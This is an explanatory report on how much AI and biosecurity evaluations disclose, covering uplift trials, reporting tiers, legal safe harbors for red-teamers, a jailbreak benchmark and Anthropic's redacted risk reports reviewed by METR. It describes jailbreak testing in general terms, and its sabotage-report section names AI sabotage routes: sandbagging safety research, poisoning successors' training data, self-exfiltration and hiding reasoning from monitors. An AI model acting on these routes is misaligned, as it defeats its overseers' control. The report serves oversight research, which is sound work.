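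One of IBBIS's staff co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft pays for the programme, so a critic who doubts the 97% figure has to ask an interested party for the evidence. The duty to give reasons for a refusal helps. The non-disclosure terms could still do harm if they stopped researchers from reporting that they had failed to replicate a result. They would do much less harm if they covered only the sequences and the code.

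Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. The scheme gives one organisation the responsibility, rules and money to manage access, which solves the problem that prevented restricted sharing of the H5N1 papers in 2012. But its task was also somewhat easier. The H5N1 papers concerned a virus that laboratories around the world had to monitor, whereas the DNA team needed to reach only a few dozen companies, most of which already belonged to a consortium.

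### What harmless stand-in tasks can show

Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, noted that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face stays confidential, and that rules often prohibit testing. AI companies release some of what they see, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 report on misuse, but they choose what to release.

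The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish the results, may unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The risk is greatest for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that require similar skills.

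Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus.

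Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The trial doesn't show that the models were useless to novices, because its 95% confidence interval ranges from model users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as the others to being 2.6 times as likely.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

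On other measures, the models may have helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of model users reached 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool the tasks after the trial because so few people had finished, so this estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

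The trial also gives some idea of why the models' help was limited. They often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to follow in text. Benchmarks of written questions, on which the models had outperformed experts, wouldn't have revealed this.

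So a proxy can test whether a chatbot teaches beginners to handle cells and equipment, but it is much harder to say how far the result applies to a weapon. The team provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. In these respects the trial was easier than a real attack. But an attacker might be a trained biologist, have more than eight weeks, or use a better model than those of mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk.

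People who fear AI-assisted weapons can say that a low success rate on harmless proxy tasks proves little about determined attackers, and sceptics can say the same about a high one. Researchers would normally check how well the proxy predicts the real task, but here the real task is making a weapon, so most of them cannot. Governments may have classified evidence that would help, but the public would have to trust their interpretation of it.

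An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial's results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, so the companies whose models were tested had a say in whether the results became public. The published result does not clearly make those companies look good or bad, and the team had registered its plans in advance, which would have made it easier to notice if the trial had been suppressed.

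### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The Forum had already suggested how much developers should reveal about tests like these. In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which its *AI-Bio Workstream* page dates to March 2025, it proposed three levels:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations, full results on public benchmarks |
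| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Detailed descriptions of possible attacks, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, ways of making the model perform better in tests |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards or with a direct need to know, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, private datasets |

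The tiers are a sensible starting point. A reader of a good Tier 1 report would know what kind of test the developer ran, on whom, and roughly what happened. Details of a Tier 3 weakness can also go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. IBBIS's restrictions have no such deadline.

Hong and colleagues published their success criteria and statistical methods in detail, whereas the Forum's brief recommends keeping the in-depth methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. Presumably they could be more open because their tasks were harmless. Proxy tasks give weaker evidence about weapons than direct tests would, but outsiders can examine that evidence.

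The brief is less convincing where it cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private. As with OpenAI's GPT-4 report, this makes it hard to tell which concern is the motive.

The tier for many items also depends on the results. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than an overall level of risk. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details should then be harmless and outsiders need them to check the claim.

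Withholding the details of alarming results is reasonable in each case but can distort the public record. Suppose ten tests have reassuring results and ten have alarming ones, and developers publish the details of nine reassuring tests and two alarming ones. Then 82% of the detailed reports are reassuring, although only half of the results were. Someone who studied only those reports would badly underestimate the danger. Developers could correct for this by publishing a count of all their tests with the overall outcome of each, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

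The rule also makes claims of danger harder to check than claims of safety. Checking claims of safety may matter more, since a false one could lead to a disaster, but a company can also profit from exaggerating danger, for instance by persuading regulators that only a few large developers should handle such models.

### Whether vetted reviewers can replace public checking

Critics of this secrecy object that outsiders have to take claims on trust, whether they are that the risk is high or that it is low. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that solid evidence on biological risks from AI was still lacking and that many studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated.

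Fear of misuse doesn't explain every omission from AI developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included some useful details that the other two lacked. If one company could safely publish a detail, danger is a weak reason for the others to omit it, unless their results were much more alarming.

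Defenders of restriction can reply that vetted reviewers can check a claim on the public's behalf, which is also the argument for letting someone outside the company read an unredacted risk report. The peer reviewers at *Science* did some of this checking. They noticed what was missing and asked for it, and the authors had to find a new way to provide it.

Having several reviewers is more reassuring if they judge independently. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing an error, the chance that all three miss it is about 6%. But biosecurity is a small field, and reviewers who share an employer, a funder or assumptions may well miss the same errors.

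It therefore matters who chooses the people allowed to see withheld findings. A scientist who doubts the DNA-screening results can apply to IBBIS for access and is entitled to an explanation if it refuses. For a developer's biological tests, the Forum's brief counts rival developers and key vendors among the trusted parties, but it describes no way for a sceptical scientist to become one.

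## Legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models

Researchers who can't see a developer's internal test results may still be able to test the released model, because anyone with an account can do so without the developer choosing them as a trusted reviewer. But most large developers forbid users to seek harmful output. These rules are meant to prevent misuse, and they also apply to researchers who seek such output only to report that the safeguards failed.

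### How rules against misuse deter researchers

A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of service, or sue them. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. Some violations of either law are crimes. It isn't clear that tricking a chatbot counts as hacking, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

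The main study of the problem is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers, many of whom had tested AI models themselves. They reported account suspensions as reprisals, but not lawsuits. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with the most by Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the affected researchers' anonymity.

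The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Southen's finding was awkward for Midjourney but would hardly have helped a criminal. Midjourney's terms warned that if users' knowing infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

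Another independent tester, Tim Boucher, told the US Copyright Office that after losing his account on one platform, he was extremely reluctant to do similar testing there or anywhere else he might lose an account.

Researchers who keep testing may also choose less risky subjects. Longpre and colleagues had heard of people studying mild failures instead of dangerous ones, or sharing results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish. Much of the outside testing concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could download Meta's Llama and test it on their own computers without risking an account ban, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Other developers' models presumably got less scrutiny as a result, whether or not they were safer.

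This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They noted that their sample excluded anyone who had decided not to do safety research, so it could not show how many people the rules had deterred.

### What seven developers offered in early 2024

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers.

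| Developer | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason for enforcement | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, but no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
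| Google | None found | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |

A safe harbor for security research covers work on flaws that allow, for example, unauthorised access to someone else's account, but it doesn't normally protect a researcher who gets a model to write hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A researcher whose finding embarrassed one of these companies would therefore depend on that company's judgement of her good faith.

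OpenAI had the broadest protection of the seven companies, and had added the part about model safety after reading an early draft of the study. The researchers still found its scope ambiguous. In another policy, OpenAI wrote that it was important for the broader world to be able to evaluate its products. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask what research exemptions its usage policy allowed, and got no reply.

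### The proposed legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. The company would treat the testing as authorised, waive any terms of service that forbade it, and speak up for the researcher if someone else sued her.

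The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, let those it suspended appeal, and restore their accounts if they had acted properly. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and test only systems the company had put in scope. They would keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. They could not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

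The protection is limited even as written. A company can waive its own right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and producing certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address those legal risks. The promises also cover only outsiders, so a company's own staff need different protections.

To run the technical safe harbor, the group proposed that researchers register their work in advance, giving their institution, the account they would use, the forbidden topics they meant to explore and a timetable. When the company's software flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check that the institution was recognised, that the flagged requests matched the plan, and that the researcher had not published flaws early. Researchers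 could appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within perhaps 30 days.

Requiring researchers to belong to a recognised institution would make bad faith much easier to spot, since a university can confirm who works there. But Southen and Boucher would probably not qualify. Universities might also become cautious under a related version of the scheme, in which they would authorise their own researchers and answer for any misuse of that access. Longpre and colleagues worried about companies favouring well-connected researchers, and this part of their proposal could make a milder form of that problem permanent.

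They published an open letter in March 2024 on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. Many of the companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Several of the same researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that companies had kept this promise unevenly, and that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

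Companies may not voluntarily promise researchers much more protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. They asked Congress to add generative AI to a proposed safe harbor for social media research. They also asked it to expand the Defense Department's AI bug bounties, which pay people to report security flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour.

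### Computer-crime and copyright law

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner, even if they call it research.

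This helps, but companies can still sue. The policy replaced one from 2014, and a later administration could replace it too. The policy also covers only security research. HackerOne (2024), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, pointed out that AI testers also look for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. A researcher who gets past a chatbot's safeguards might argue that she has found a security flaw, but one who shows that the chatbot gives women worse career advice probably couldn't.

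A copyright exemption looked more promising at first. The Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and petitioners asked it to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including research on biased and harmful output. Klyman and colleagues reported that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption. But Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

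Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered, but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she found the harms researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the rule's conclusion that an exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns". She was right about the account bans, because an exemption from copyright law would not have required any company to restore Boucher's account.

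According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the refusal also rested on a lack of proof that Section 1201 significantly deterred researchers. Petitioners had to show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it was more likely than not. Deterrence is hard to prove because people who abandon a project rarely leave a record of it. The sample in Longpre and colleagues' study had the same gap. Petitioners who try again in the next round, due in 2027, will need statements like Boucher's from many more people.

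The researchers did gain a clarification from the Copyright Office that common AI research techniques don't violate Section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). A company could still close their accounts or sue them under other laws, so Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, went too far in taking this to mean that good-faith researchers could use the listed techniques without fear. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* adds that breaking encryption for AI research other than security research is probably still illegal.

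### What companies offered in early 2026

The Justice Department had not issued the further guidance on AI that HackerOne wanted, so the company wrote its own rules. On 20 January 2026 it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can choose to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims. This is close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it gives researchers' accounts less protection, because a limited exemption from the terms does not commit an adopter to hearing appeals or restoring access.

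The framework applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, it can authorise tests of the chatbot. But if the flaw is in the underlying model, the researcher may also need the model developer's permission. The framework therefore depends heavily on whether the few companies that build the leading models adopt it. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the framework.

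CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selected members of its testing network through applications, commissioned the work and decided who did it. Some members worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply separately to study safety and misuse. These programmes suit researchers who want OpenAI's cooperation, but they don't protect researchers it turns down.

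Anthropic's disclosure policy covered people who tested its systems only to find a reportable vulnerability and did no more than was needed to prove it existed. They were not to tell anyone else about the flaw without notice from the company. Anthropic also wrote that it fully supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. A fixed period, such as the usual 90 days, would strengthen this promise, because a company that controls the timing can delay publication indefinitely.

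### Whether attackers could claim good faith

One objection to all these schemes is that an attacker can call himself a researcher. Klyman and colleagues answered that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because some attackers can't find flaws without help, and a tester's report might leak before the developer has fixed anything. Shevlane and Dafoe also gave good reasons to doubt that the lessons of software security apply to AI.

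The better defense of a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue, is that it protects people based on their conduct rather than their job title. A scammer gains little from this promise if he has to report the flaw he is exploiting, keep it confidential and avoid harming anyone. If he does none of this, the company can still sue him.

Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is more difficult, because an attacker could pose as a researcher. Companies stop a lot of misuse by suspending accounts, and an attacker who delays suspension for a week may get everything he wanted, even if his claim is later rejected. Advance registration would make posing as a researcher much harder, since he would need an institution to vouch for him and a plan that matched his requests. He might still break into a real researcher's account.

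The remaining risk depends on the subject. An impostor who spends a week collecting examples of biased hiring advice does very little harm. If he is after instructions for a weapon, one answer might be enough to cause serious harm, and a review of his conduct would come too late. It therefore makes sense to give most testing a broad safe harbor and reserve the most dangerous subjects for vetted researchers. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect research into everything that usage policies prohibit, though they admitted that their proposal needed more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence on its effects.

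A company can also make the opposite mistake and accuse an honest critic of bad faith. An independent reviewer would help with both mistakes, which is a strong reason not to let the company decide alone.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

Researchers who are safe from reprisals still need to know whom to tell about a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and social science. Longpre and Appel wrote that many researchers never report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer even though several have the same problem.

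The proposal has four parts:

- a standard report, with the system's details, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates and tags to help developers set priorities
- legal wording with which developers can promise not to sue if there is no evidence that a researcher broke their rules
- bounties for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws
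- a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected and decide when the public should hear of them

The legal wording protects researchers slightly more than the 2024 version, under which they might have had to justify their conduct in court. Under the new wording, a company would need evidence against them before it could act.

In the invented chatbot failure described earlier, requests of a certain form got past the safeguards in nine of ten attempts. The standard report includes how often a flaw appears, but with only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The researcher therefore makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 90, which narrows the range to between 83% and 94%.

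She then tries the same requests on two other developers' models. They work 60 times in 100 on the second model and 5 times in 100 on the third. Today she might write only to the first developer. Under the proposal, she sends one report to the center, which forwards it to all three developers, to a company whose homework app runs on the first model, and to a website that hosts copies of the second model for download.

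The first developer blocks the requests within two weeks, which also protects the homework app. The second releases a repaired version, but because many people keep using the old copies, the developer asks for 60 days beyond the usual 90. The third has little to repair, but its engineers may be able to explain why their safeguards held. Nobody would have thought to ask them if the researcher had written only to the first developer.

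The center now has to decide about the extension. It could publish a summary on day 90 with the success rates and the names of the developers that have finished their repairs, but withhold the exact inputs while the old copies are still widely used. Users would learn that they should update, and the second developer could not use the delay to hide the flaw.

Telling more organisations also increases the chance of a leak. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, as Conjecture assumes, the chance that all five recipients here would keep it is 77%. If the first model ran inside twenty products and the center told every company, that chance would be below 36%. The center could reduce the risk by telling the model developers first and the app makers only if they had something to fix. The homework app in this example needed no action, so the center could have told its maker later.

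Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports. But a developer that receives the exact inputs a researcher used can search its logs for the account that sent them, so an anonymous researcher would still need the company's promise not to punish her.

Contributors to the proposal came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and several universities. Developers' involvement should make them more likely to accept the system. The contributors also included people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services, and this may explain why the proposal recommends platforms like theirs. The recommendation could still be right, since a company email address alone is a poor way to track a repair. Funding the center is a harder problem, because if it relied on developers' money, it would have to refuse its own funders' requests for more time.

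### The MLCommons benchmark

Researchers who test many models at once have to decide how much to publish about them. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, faced this decision in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models resisted jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

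Maple and colleagues selected 24 harmful requests for each of eleven subjects, including violent crime, hate and weapons, and gave them to eight models both directly and in disguised forms. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. It varied greatly between models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so if every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Some of the larger models may have recognised the disguise and refused without understanding the request.

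All eight models have downloadable weights, so under MLCommons' rules a developer could block publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Researchers testing the closed models that most people use would again face the problem of terms of service.

MLCommons sorted its results like this:

| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results for a particular subject or type of attack |
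| Results for each subject and type of attack, averaged over all models | The specific attacks, the disguised requests and the code |
| The scoring rules and the measured error rates of the automated judges | The judges' component models, instructions and decision thresholds |

MLCommons withheld the attacks partly because it feared misuse. It treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could do, not the typical harm. It was also concerned that developers might train their models to pass the published test without making them safer in general.

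MLCommons withheld the results for individual models for a different reason. It had only 24 requests per subject, and its automated judges made more errors than it had aimed for, so it could not give a meaningful margin of error. It plans to publish most of these figures once it can. Child-safety experts had advised that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation, so withholding them has a real drawback. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models.

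This is a much better explanation than most developers have given for their own omissions, because it gives a reason for each restriction. But anyone choosing a model can't tell from the averages which ones to avoid. A hospital, for example, can see only that the eight models together became less safe under attack on a given subject.

Independent checking is the weakest part so far. MLCommons reserves the full evidence for auditors and trusted researchers, and wants verification to depend on more than developers' assurances. The only review of the attacks it reports is by one of its member organisations. This provides some check, but a review by someone with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

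### The unpublished US exercise

In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence as part of its ARIA programme. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise.

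A participant confirmed this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to office that month. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED article, people familiar with the matter said NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected that the reason was resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

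The political explanation is plausible but rests on unnamed sources who disagreed about the details. NIST did release some of the programme's work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration itself called for this kind of testing, although it also wanted NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

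Staff from the companies attended the exercise, so they may have learned enough to fix their own systems. Other developers whose systems had the same flaws did not have that chance, and the Disclosure Coordination Center is meant to fill that gap.

None of the reported reasons for withholding the findings was that they would help attackers. If that had been the worry, NIST could have removed the 139 methods and published the rest, much as MLCommons did two years later. Participants had reportedly found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use. Publishing that criticism would have helped organisations applying the framework without helping attackers.

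## Risk reports published with passages removed

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are, with some passages removed. NIST could have done the same with its unpublished study. Anthropic writes a full report, marks the passages it wants to keep private, and in some cases gives the full and redacted versions to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer reads the hidden passages, questions Anthropic's staff, and publishes an opinion on whether the report's conclusion holds and whether the cuts affect it.

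The public still can't check the hidden evidence, but a second party's review offers some assurance if the reviewer saw enough of it and was free to disagree.

### Anthropic's sabotage report of 2025

Anthropic first tried the full arrangement in 2025, with a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe, so it counts as an accident, not misuse. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

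Anthropic (2025) removed some text because it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate ...". METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, described the cuts in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could be confident the rest of the text was complete.

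METR agreed that the removed passages fitted Anthropic's two reasons for removing them, and thought the cuts struck a reasonable balance. But in explaining that view, METR weighed transparency against Anthropic's competitive interest and did not describe any particular misuse. Details about training methods and differences between models are mostly useful to rivals, so most of the cuts were probably made for commercial reasons.

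Only two of the hidden items mattered to METR's verdict. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so three times the computing power with algorithms twice as efficient gives six times the effective compute. A very large increase would have made it less safe to assume that Opus 4 was only moderately more capable than its predecessor. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether the report's conclusions applied to both.

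METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but asked it to summarise them. In the final report, Anthropic said it had given METR the estimate and some details of the differences. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument rest on evidence they can't see, but they still don't know how large the increase was.

### What METR learned by asking questions

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. This was the most valuable part of the review, though it had little to do with the redactions. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing suspicious thoughts in its chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to hide bad plans, as OpenAI had noted with o1.

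Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only compared the full and redacted versions would have missed this, because Anthropic itself held the mistaken belief.

METR also reported its disagreements with Anthropic. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals without reasoning about them in words, and that Anthropic was overconfident in its ability to detect this. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, although METR had found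 some new ones.

Some of the checks were weak. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates. It wanted to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one such employee by publication. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. It requested no changes, and METR says the process did not alter its conclusions or tone. But METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would use this right to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve the findings. This understanding held for a mostly favourable review, but a harsh one would test it better.

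### The rules Anthropic adopted in 2026

Anthropic kept the practice for Claude Opus 4.6. It promised in its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 to ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate, and METR (2026) published a review based on an unredacted copy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a danger threshold for automated AI research, and that it didn't want to rely only on subjective assessments of whether they had.

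Later that month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It lists four reasons for removing text from the public version of a report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The words "include but are not limited to" precede the list, so Anthropic could also remove text for other reasons.

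Anthropic tightened some of the rules over the next five months and loosened another:

| Rule | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July version |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of cuts | No explicit duty | Anthropic must disclose that each cut exists and aims to justify it briefly |
| Choice of outside reviewer | Anthropic consults its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust must approve the choice |
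| Review on request | None | The trust can demand one |
| Employees who see the full text | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200; other regular staff see a version with minimal cuts |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's new powers make the review more independent of management.

The last change means fewer employees can compare the public version with the full text, and Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if the public version is misleading. But a smaller group is also less likely to leak the full text. If each employee is 99.9% likely to keep a secret, there is an 82% chance that 200 employees all keep it and a 14% chance that 2,000 do. With fewer readers, Anthropic may write down things it would otherwise leave out of even the full report.

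Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust asks for one or the report meets two conditions. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Second, it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

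The first condition seems too strict. Readers of a heavily redacted report on a less capable model also need someone to check it, especially if the model could help make weapons. If the report wrongly places a model below the threshold, a review is no longer automatically required and happens only if the trust asks for one.

When a full review happens, the rules are fairly strong. Anthropic may hide text from the reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning, the risks and the redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

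### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under the new policy, redacts the title of one appendix as well as its contents. The appendix falls between a list of protection levels and a section on the security of model weights, but readers can't tell its subject from the heading.

METR reviewed the section on automated AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) also draws on evidence from METR's earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. During that earlier review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of the section and explained the differences, so readers can trace how its opinion changed.

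The August report showed that any such review is limited by what the company knows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' traffic for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had not considered these contractors' platforms a source of risk. It now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". A reviewer who had read the full February report would not have found the gap there, because Anthropic did not know about it.

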